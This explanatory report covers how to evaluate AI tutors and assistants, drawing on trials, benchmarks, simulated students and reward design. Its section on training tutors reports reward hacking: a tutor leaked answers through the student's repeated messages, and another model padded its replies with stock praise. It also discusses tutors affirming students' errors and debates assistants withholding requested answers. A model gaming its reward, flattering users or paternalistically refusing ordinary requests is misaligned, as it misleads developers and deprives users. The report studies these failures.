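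| What to log | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts before help | Share of help requests that follow at least one attempt at the problem | Whether students try first or go straight to the AI |
| Help after errors | Share of mistakes after which the student gets help before moving on | Whether the explanations reach the students who need them |
| Content of requests | Share of messages with a question or a step of reasoning | Whether students think about the problem or just ask for the answer |
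| Time on other study | Weekly minutes of reading, classwork, other software and other chatbots, in both groups | Whether the tutor adds to other study or replaces it |
| Later unaided scores | The same test for everyone, weeks later and without AI | Whether students learned anything that lasted |

The evaluator should check what each percentage is measured against. In Tennessee, 96% of students used the tutor, but the typical student used it in only 17% of sessions with a mistake. The first figure alone suggests the tutor was a success, even though the second suggests that students mostly ignored it. It is also better to count clicks on suggested prompts separately from typed messages, since a click takes no thought.

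Researchers should record help before an attempt separately from help after a mistake. NUMI offered a "Help me get started" button before an attempt and step-by-step help after a mistake. Among students who got the first question wrong, those with the AI did slightly better on the second question. Most of this advantage could have come from the button, so researchers who counted all "AI help" together could wrongly credit the step-by-step help.

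Time spent on other study is the hardest item to measure, because course software records only what students do in it, not when they read a printed textbook or ask ChatGPT. A short weekly survey of both groups would capture some of this time. In Tennessee the question was simpler, because attendance at the remedial sessions was 94% in both groups. Khan Academy therefore replaced other remedial work rather than adding to it.

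Instructors' own grades are a poor choice for the later test, as the Maryland trial shows. Progress inside the tutor isn't enough either. Among students without the AI, NUMI's requirement of three correct answers in a row raised the share who managed this by 29 percentage points, but they did no better a week later. This requirement was much weaker than the second quiz in mastery learning, because students could keep trying similar problems until they got three right by luck. Oreopoulos and colleagues also included questions in the later test on a topic that each student had not practised. The AI made no difference on the matching unpractised question, which makes it less likely that the AI group was simply better at maths.

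Together, these records can show a developer what to fix. Suppose two tutors both leave scores unchanged after a term. Students using the first tutor get help after 15% of their mistakes, and a randomised comparison shows that this help improves their next attempt. Students using the second get help after 80% of their mistakes but do no better on the next problem. The first developer needs to get students to use the help more often, while the second needs to write better explanations.

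## Expert ratings, simulated students and training on learning gain

Developers trying to improve explanations can't run a term-long trial of every draft. Even the GRE trial, whose sessions lasted less than three hours, took two months and more than 2,000 people. Companies had released several newer models by the time the results came out. So developers use substitutes for human learners. They ask experts to rate the teaching, have a language model score it, or have another one simulate a student. A substitute is useful only if the explanations it scores highly also teach people more.

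### Ratings of lesson plans and conversations

Northcutt and colleagues tried two substitutes alongside the GRE trial. For one, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans that different AI models had written for the same student. The tutors saw the student's marked first test but not the names of the models. In 2,028 comparisons, they judged how well each plan's topics were chosen, grouped, ordered and timed, and whether the plan taught useful test-taking strategies. They also judged whether the practice problems were accurate, matched the student's mistakes and had the right difficulty.

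The experts rated Anthropic's Opus models especially highly. On lesson planning, they rated Opus 5 clearly above nine of the other twelve versions. But students taught by Opus 5 gained 12.6 percentage points, the third-lowest gain among the 12 AI tutors that taught both halves of the exam.

The other substitute was a set of six automatic checks for signs of good teaching in the transcripts. One checked whether at least four of the tutor's messages contained a question mark or an invitation to respond. Others checked for requests to explain an answer, or for an early invitation to try a problem. The table shows the average number of checks met per session and the gains adjusted for first-test scores.

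| Tutor | Rules met in an average session | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning | 87% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |

Human tutors met the fewest rules, although their students learned about as much as the AI tutors' students. They met fewer rules partly because they taught by video call, while the AI tutors typed. Human tutors asked the student to try a problem within their first five turns in only 10% of sessions, but on a call those turns may be greetings. Two of the rules matched at least 99% of sessions for every AI tutor, so those rules couldn't be used to distinguish between the AI tutors.

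Northcutt and colleagues did not check whether the rules predict learning. From their figures for all 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between rules met and learning gain comes out at about −0.01. That looks damning, but the trial could hardly have recognised a good rating either. The variance of the 12 gains is about 1.77, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.45 of it. Even a rating that tracked the tutors' true effects perfectly would then be expected to have a correlation with the measured gains of only

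$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1.45}{1.77}} \approx 0.4$$

With 12 tutors, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't support using these ratings to predict learning, but it doesn't show that they are useless either.

Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped some low-rated models match human tutors, because in maths, students who got faster replies sent more messages and solved more problems. But across the 12 tutors, reply time was almost uncorrelated with learning gain (−0.01).

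Students could press a button if they disagreed with the AI's marking, and did so for about 11% of the maths problems they answered with GPT-5.4 mini. Models whose examples the experts rated as more accurate got fewer of these disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Experts seem to be good at spotting models that write faulty problems, which is useful even if they can't tell which lesson will teach more.

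Instructing a model to teach in the recommended way had no consistent effect. In a pilot with three models, the detailed prompts included instructions to let students try before giving hints and to ask them for explanations. Students gained 8.9 points with these prompts and 14.3 with brief ones. With two later models, students gained 3 to 5 points more with the detailed prompts. None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment, and the later groups took part at different times.

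### What tutoring benchmarks score

Benchmarks test every model on the same teaching situations and score the replies automatically. According to Northcutt and colleagues, TutorBench uses conversations that experts wrote around invented students. A language model marks each reply against criteria written for that conversation.

MathTutorBench tests whether a model can work out what a student has misunderstood and respond well. A separately trained model scores the teaching. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) used this scoring model to compare AI tutors' replies with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in a real conversation. On one set of conversations, it rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's reply above the teacher's 75% of the time, and rated the reply from a tutor the researchers had trained above the teacher's 89% of the time.

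The scoring model rates a single reply, and nobody tests a student afterwards, so the ratings don't show that this tutor teaches better than a teacher nine times out of ten. In the GRE trial, the AI tutors also did better than human tutors under the transcript rules, but the students learned about equally well from both.

Macina and colleagues also used TutorMoments, which restarts real tutoring sessions partway through with a language model as the student. Another model scores qualities such as how far the tutor pushes for careful reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 on this quality with a plain prompt, and 0.92 when the prompt included the scoring criteria. The higher score may reflect better teaching, or only more of the behavior that the criteria reward. A benchmark without learners can't distinguish the two. Developers who compare models on it should at least give them all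 the same prompt.

### Training a tutor on a simulated student's gain

Macina and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their tutor, Eduardo, rewarding it for how much a simulated student had improved after each conversation instead of for people's approval. They wanted it to handle the assistance dilemma, the choice between giving help and holding it back, better than ordinary chatbots do.

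The training uses 8,671 pairs of maths problems. In one pair, the tutor discusses this problem: if *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0, find *m*² − 2*m* + 1. The test problem has the same structure: if *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0, find *r*² − 5*r* + 10. Nobody needs to solve either equation. The first one already says that *m*² − 2*m* is 7, so the answer is 8, and the same reasoning gives 14 for the test problem. Each round of training has five steps:

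1. The simulated student tries the test problem 16 times before any teaching. It is an ordinary small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose prompt doesn't tell it to act confused, so its mistakes are real. It solved the test problem above in 6 of 16 attempts.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the other problem. The tutor gets up to 11 messages and sees neither the test problem nor the official answer.
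3. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)". The student's own messages stay visible.
4. The student tries the test problem 16 more times, with only those messages to help it.
5. Another language model reads the conversation and checks two conditions: that the tutor said nothing false, and that it did not hand over the solution. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as handing it over, even if the tutor phrases it as a question.

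The reward starts from Hake's normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. If the student solves a share $p_0$ of its attempts before the conversation and $p_1$ afterwards, the gain is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_1 > p_0 \\[2ex] p_1 - p_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\Delta & \text{if the tutor met both conditions and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if the tutor met both conditions and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if the tutor broke either condition} \end{cases}$$

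The factor γ is 1 for concise tutors and shrinks when the tutor's messages or its private reasoning get too long.

Suppose the student solves 11 of 16 attempts after the conversation. It has gained 5 of the 10 it was missing, so

$$\Delta = \frac{11/16 - 6/16}{1 - 6/16} = 0.5$$

A concise tutor that met both conditions gets a reward of 0.5. If each of its messages were 50% longer than the limit, γ would be 0.8 and the reward would be 0.4. If it gave away the solution, the reward would be −0.2, however well the student did. A tutor that met both conditions but confused the student, so that the student succeeded in only 4 of 16 attempts, gets −0.125.

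### Why the tutor kept giving away solutions

Hiding the tutor's words was supposed to make it pointless to tell the student the answer. To test this, Macina and colleagues retrained the smallest version of Eduardo several times, leaving out one part of the method each time.

| Training method | Dialogues in which the tutor gave the solution | Simulated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31% | 0.25 |
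| Without the two conditions | 61% | 0.23 |
| Without a new test problem | 47% | 0.23 |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 13%, but many replies were blank | 0.24 |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, and the student's gain barely changed. Giving the solution away no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The tutor could get around the hiding by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's own visible messages. The researchers saw this during development and had the judge reject it.

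The simulated gain is also a poor way to rank tutors. Two models that gave the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while all the competent tutors produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the student's own attempts, whatever the tutor did. The comparison in the table used one small model, with each version trained only once, so its smaller differences may be due to chance.

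Training also changed how the largest version of Eduardo taught. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, although the researchers had not rewarded them directly. Explanations fell from 19% to 4%, which is less surprising because the conditions penalized explanations that revealed too much.

Good tutors gradually withdraw their help, for example by setting a problem for the student to solve alone. Training also eliminated this practice, which was probably harmful. Its benefit appears over several problems, but Eduardo's reward covered only one, so independent work could never be rewarded. A developer could fix this by rewarding the gain over a series of problems, with less help on each successive one.

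### Rewards that are easier to cheat

An earlier system, TutorRL, which Macina and Sachan helped develop, retests the student on the same problem while the student can still see the whole conversation. Macina and colleagues say the tutor can earn the reward most easily by stating the answer, because the student can copy it. In the example above, a tutor could write "8" and the student would get a perfect score without understanding why the answer is right.

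TutorRL's reward includes a penalty for giving away answers. This penalty conflicts with the other part of the reward, so the result depends on how the developer weights the two. When Macina and colleagues tested a TutorRL model on their own problems, it gave the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the model it was built on.

Other developers reward the teaching itself instead of the student's test results. In a side experiment, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, trained a small model with a larger one as judge. The judge gave each conversation one point for each of five qualities: managing the student's mental load, encouraging active learning, prompting reflection, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The model soon began almost every message with phrases such as "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're", and the researchers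 decided not to use it. Something similar can happen when developers train on people's preferences, because the reward there also depends on how the teaching looks.

Tio and colleagues also worried that rewarding encouragement teaches tutors to agree with mistakes. Another language model found 40 cases in which their trained tutor affirmed something false or failed to correct it. That was 0.27 cases per thousand words, the lowest rate of the six models they compared. But the untrained models made one such error each and produced fewer than a thousand words each, too little text to show whether training made the problem worse.

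Newer judge-based rewards are designed to close some of these loopholes. *PEARL* (2026) scores eight aspects of a conversation, including accuracy and whether the tutor leaks the answer. *TACT* (2026), a system for teaching English, combines five quality scores with penalties for unacceptable, off-task or over-helpful replies. Eduardo also relies on a judge, but only for two yes-or-no questions, which a person can check more easily than a score for curiosity. None of these checks can show that a student learned.

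### Do simulated students learn as people do?

Macina and colleagues evaluated Eduardo only with language models and recorded conversations, and they acknowledge that a frozen model lacks a person's working memory, feelings and misconceptions. A frozen model also can't retain anything, because its "learning" consists of having its own earlier messages in its context. It therefore can't show whether a student would remember a lesson a week later.

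The results also give reason to doubt the simulated student, because it gained equally whether the tutor gave away solutions often or seldom. In the Turkish trial, students whose chatbot would give them full solutions scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on the exam than students whose chatbot only gave hints. Developers couldn't detect this kind of harm with a simulated student that learns just as much when it is told the answer.

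Simulated students also make different mistakes from real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 real maths conversations from the platform Eedi. They asked language models to write the student's next message and compared it with the real one. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same one only 2% of the time. A much smaller model trained on real conversations did so 8% of the time. This is a serious problem for testing explanations, because an explanation of a sign error can't help a simulated student who never makes sign errors.

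A simulated student can sound like a real one, but the model could still learn from explanations that would baffle a person. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), education experts tried to pick out the real student's reply from three candidates. They chose the simulated student's reply 41.7% of the time and the real student's 42.1%.

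A more promising approach is to train a simulator on the records of particular people. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 60 learners of chess, English writing and maths. Its simulators predicted a chess player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4. The advantage was small in maths, where they predicted 64% of the student's answers correctly, compared with 61%.

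Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator corrected a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. The maths simulators did so 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. The score depends on whether the simulator's reply matches the correct answer, not on whether it matches what the real student did next. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so the real learners never read it. A higher score therefore means the simulator is easier to teach, which may make it less realistic. In the British trial, only 65% of pupils corrected their answer after a written hint.

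The researchers also trained a chess tutor, using a simulated student that had learned from many players' records instead of one person's. Competitive players found no misleading errors in 91% of this tutor's responses, compared with 76% before this training and 72% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But only the first tutor's reward included a check on whether it described the board correctly, so the improvement may have come from this check rather than from the simulated student. The players also rated the first tutor's guidance higher, though the study did not measure whether anyone got better at chess.

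Even a carefully specified simulator can be unsuitable for testing explanations. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers must state what a simulated learner knows and how it learns. Tio and colleagues did so for their main system, which chooses the order of topics. Once their simulated student has mastered a topic's prerequisites, its chance of answering correctly depends only on how many exchanges it has had on that topic. If a topic takes four exchanges, the chance is 25% after one and 50% after two. This is reasonable for comparing the order of topics, but the simulated student would learn as much from nonsense as from a good explanation.

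*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compares simulated results for one tutoring system with a classroom pilot. The simulation correctly predicted that simple question answering would work well, but it overestimated how well tutoring would work, especially for students who knew less. It also did not reveal a fault that made the system repeat quiz questions, which two participants noticed. The comparison covered students' experience and behaviour, not their learning.

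*Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, recommends using simulated students alongside people, not in place of them, which seems right for now. Simulated students are good for finding tutors that crash, repeat themselves or give away answers, since a developer can confirm these faults by reading the transcript.

### Checking a substitute against a small human trial

An evaluator can rule out some substitutes without recruiting anyone, by testing them on finished trials. A simulated student that practises with the two Turkish chatbots should do worse on the exam after using the unrestricted one. If it does equally well with both, it would also miss similar harm in a new tutor. The evaluator can also have a judge score the public GRE transcripts and check whether the scores predict students' gains. But the judge may give a conversation a high score simply because the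 student understood quickly.

A substitute that passes still needs a test on new explanations. Suppose a developer has measured a simulated student's gain from each of 100 explanations of positive medical test results. An evaluator takes the ten with the highest gains and the ten with the lowest, and randomly assigns 112 people to each set. Each person takes a first test, reads one explanation from their set and takes a second test without help. About eleven people read each explanation, which is too few to judge any single one but enough to compare the two sets.

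If the analysis adjusts for first-test scores, this trial has up to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The real chance is somewhat lower because the explanations within each set also differ in quality. Using ten explanations per set instead of one is still worthwhile, because a difference between two single texts could come from something the substitute didn't measure.

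Suppose the simulated student's scores differ by 0.8 standard deviations between the two sets, and people's scores differ by 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.46. (These numbers are invented.) The substitute can tell good explanations from bad ones, but it exaggerates the difference:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.8} \approx 31\%$$

The developer could then expect roughly a third of a simulated improvement to carry over to real users, although the interval runs from 5% to 58%.

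A substitute measure may pass the easy test of distinguishing the best explanations from the worst, yet may not show which of two good explanations is better. Developers usually need that finer comparison near the end of a project, and testing whether a substitute can make it takes many more people. To detect a difference of 0.2, for example, the evaluator needs about 250 people per group, even after adjusting for first-test scores.

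The evaluator also has to repeat the check after using the substitute for training. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that were rare in the original 100 explanations, such as getting the student to repeat the answer. The safest check compares people taught by the tutor before this training with people taught by it afterwards. Some of them should take another test a few weeks later, because a student model that retains nothing between conversations can't predict what they will remember.

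## When an AI assistant should aim for understanding

A tutor's explanation has failed if the student still can't solve the next problem alone. But most people who ask an AI assistant for help are not students, and many won't face a similar problem again. Someone who asks for a translation of a Portuguese menu usually doesn't want to learn the language. Before testing what users learned, an evaluator should find out whether they wanted to be able to do the task alone, had to make or check a decision, or wanted only the result.

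### One spreadsheet formula, three purposes

Suppose someone has a table of 80 sales below a header row. Column A gives the region, column B the month and column C the amount. They ask an assistant how to add up the March sales in the North, and it replies with this formula:

`=SUMIFS(C2:C81, A2:A81, "North", B2:B81, "March")`

It adds the amounts in column C from every row where column A reads "North" and column B reads "March".

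An office worker who has just taken over the monthly sales report wants to learn to write its formulas, so a learning test is the right measure. The evaluator closes the chat, opens a table of staff hours and asks the worker to write a formula for the total hours the night team worked in June. For a harder test, the evaluator could ask which regions sold less in March than in February, which takes more than one total.

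A manager deciding whether to put the total in a budget may never need to write a formula, but does need to notice a wrong one. If the ranges stop at row 50, the spreadsheet shows a total that leaves out the last 31 sales, with no error message. The evaluator can show the manager several right and wrong formulas with their totals, and count how many right ones the manager accepts and how many wrong ones the manager rejects. This resembles the check with flawed explanations, except that the manager has to act on the answer. The most useful explanation might skip syntax and suggest filtering the table to the North and March, then adding up the remaining rows.

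A third person needs the total for one email. The assistant succeeds if it gives the right total quickly. A learning test would wrongly count this as a failure if the person remembered nothing. The evaluator should check the total in the person's own file, because a formula that looks correct can still miss a row where someone typed "North" with a stray space after it.

| What the user wants | What a good reply adds to the formula | What to measure |
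|---|---|---|
| To write such formulas alone | An explanation and a similar total to work out | Score on new tables, without the assistant |
| To decide whether to use the total | A quick way to check it | Share of right totals accepted and share of wrong totals rejected |
| Only the total | Nothing | Whether the total is right, and how long it took |

If learning the formula takes ten extra minutes and saves one minute per use, it takes ten uses to make up the time. The office worker will use it that often within a year, but the person writing the email never will. Fast assistants make the saving even smaller, so time alone will seldom justify a lesson. Responsibility for mistakes is a better reason to teach. If a wrong total in the email would cost money and nobody else would catch it, the person writing it is in the same position as the manager.

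In a trial, the evaluator can set the purpose by telling participants in advance that they will take an unaided test, or by paying them for good decisions or for fast, correct results. With ordinary users, the assistant can take a few seconds to ask whether they want to be able to do the task themselves next time.

### Programmers learning a new library

At work these purposes often mix, because people have to learn new tools while getting a job done. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant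 running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it and could find errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code so that slips in syntax wouldn't affect the scores.

Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which would be about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size is −0.74. With only 26 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about −1.30 to −0.18 by a rough calculation, so the true loss could be small or very large. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four programmers without AI ran out of time on the second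 program.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical AI user, and more of the errors in the group without AI involved Trio itself. Fixing them gave that group practice for the quiz. Programmers also need to be able to find errors to check code written by an AI, so the result matters even to people who never plan to write such code alone.

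Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
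| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the programmers without AI, so half of the AI users seem to have lost nothing by using it. The 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. But the AI users chose how to use the assistant, and programmers who already understood more may have asked better questions. The two people who asked about the AI's code after getting it had otherwise worked much like the four who just took it. Asking about the code afterwards may therefore be an easy remedy, but two people are too few to establish that. Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

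Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could, for a fixed fee of $150. This suited people who only wanted the result, but the quiz measured learning. The comparison is still fair because both groups had the same instructions, but programmers who needed Trio for their jobs might have used the assistant differently and lost less learning. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents that write whole programs, since users do even less. That seems likely, although they tested only a chat assistant and gave the quiz straight afterwards.

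Participants in an unaided test may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and in the second about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens.

### Explanations for people who have to decide

An explanation that helps someone make a decision should make them more likely to reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with AI advice, with or without an explanation in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation into parts.

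The overall improvement came from people following right advice more often. When the advice was wrong, they corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference well within chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Breaking the advice into parts also raised appropriate reliance overall, but it made people measurably less likely to correct the AI's mistakes.

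The overall figure can be misleading. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and there are only two options, so a person who rejects wrong advice chooses correctly.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Accepts everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 40% | 38% | 0% |
| Correct decisions overall | 72% | 75% | 80% |

The person who accepts all the advice without reading anything makes the best decisions, and would do even better with a more accurate AI. Accepting everything may even be sensible if nobody can pick out the AI's mistakes, but then the explanations serve no purpose. To show whether an explanation helped, an evaluator should report the share of wrong advice that people rejected alongside the overall figure. Subtracting the share of right advice they rejected gives a single score, which is 40 − 20 = 20 without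 explanations, 38 − 16 = 22 with them, and 0 for the person who accepts everything.

People may judge advice better if they can see the evidence behind it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and made more use of its explanations (0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence relied on the system less. Sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence, so this doesn't prove that evidence makes anyone more careful. But evidence gives the manager with the sales total something to check the formula against, whereas an explanation from the same assistant may repeat the formula's mistake.

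### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, and organised it around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of the values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But the value OpenAI calls the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, or "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

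These two values can conflict. A lesson on formulas would strengthen the abilities of the person writing the email, but they only asked for a total. On such conflicts, OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out something the user could regret, such as sending an angry email, but the user decides. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

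Anthropic sets a similar standard in *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document's example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. Askell and colleagues count supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care, but they also call paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

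Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so an evaluator still has to check. To apply Anthropic's standard, the evaluator can give people an unaided test, tell them how they scored and how much time the AI saved them, then ask whether they would use it the same way again. Some of the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment might have said no, because they commented that they felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to the library. But only a quarter of all participants left comments, so we can't tell how common such regrets were.

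### Whether to teach people who haven't asked

Some people think an assistant should protect its users' abilities even when they only ask for a result. The forum essay *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that AI systems which merely do what people intend will wear away human agency, and that protecting it should be a goal of its own. Users can hardly object to a loss they don't notice, and the Turkish students who copied from the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less. The loss can also harm other people, for example when a programmer can't find the fault in code that a hospital depends on.

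The losses in the Turkish trial and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are the best evidence for this view. Shen and Tamkin also cite research in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a performance review, but the improvement disappeared when those people next worked alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds field data showing that newer groups of users practise in a way consistent with heavy AI use, though the data can't show that AI is the cause.

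This evidence is mostly about people who failed to learn something new. It doesn't show that people lose skills they already have, which would be a stronger reason to interfere. It also doesn't support the essay's claim that such a decline is inevitable, because the Middlebury College students who could use ChatGPT freely scored higher on the first test than those who couldn't.

The opposing view is that adults can decide for themselves what is worth learning. Nobody expects an accountant to make a client work out their own tax return. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". In March 2026, before the revision, OpenAI cited "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as its reason for not training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. An assistant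 also often can't tell why someone is asking, and each wrong guess wastes that person's time.

Some of the evidence also supports this side. The four programmers who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, compared with an average of 23 minutes for those without AI, so delegating can save time. Withholding the answer doesn't seem necessary for learning, since the five programmers who got code and also asked for explanations averaged about 75% on the quiz. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings were available, 21 asked for an explanation at least once without being required to. The Turkish chatbot that withheld solutions avoided the loss, but students who used it learned no more than those who used their books.

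None of these studies measured how ordinary users react when an assistant won't give them an answer, or how many later wish it had taught them more. Until someone does, it seems better to offer a lesson than to impose one. An adult who asks for a formula should get it, with a short explanation they can skip. Withholding the formula is easier to justify when the user has agreed to it, or when a teacher has set the problem as practice. A way to check the result is worth adding even if the user didn't ask for one, because it takes only a line or two and could prevent a serious mistake.

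### Study modes

A study mode lets users say that they want to learn. Shen and Tamkin mention Study Mode in ChatGPT and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Users who switch one on get more guidance or explanation than usual. The assistant no longer has to guess their purpose, and making them work for an answer isn't paternalistic, because they chose the mode.

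But people who don't realise they aren't learning have no reason to switch the mode on. Instructors controlled the setting in the Maryland trial, and only two of them had the guided mode on at the end of the term. A user's purpose can also change from one question to the next. The office worker may want to learn the formula but not how to change the colours in a chart. The assistant could instead give the formula and then offer a similar total for the user to work out, which is close to what the two highest-scoring AI users did on their own.

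To test a study mode, an evaluator can recruit people who say they want to learn, randomly give half of them the study mode and the other half the ordinary assistant, and test everyone without AI a few weeks later.

A good result would still not justify making study mode the default. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users want to learn, 80 want only the answer, and guided replies take five minutes longer. A default study mode would add 400 minutes in total for those 80 people. An optional offer that takes five seconds to read would add about eight minutes in total for all 100 users. Some people will decline the offer and later wish they had accepted. A developer could estimate how many by asking people, a month after they declined, whether they had needed the formula again and whether they would now rather have learned it.
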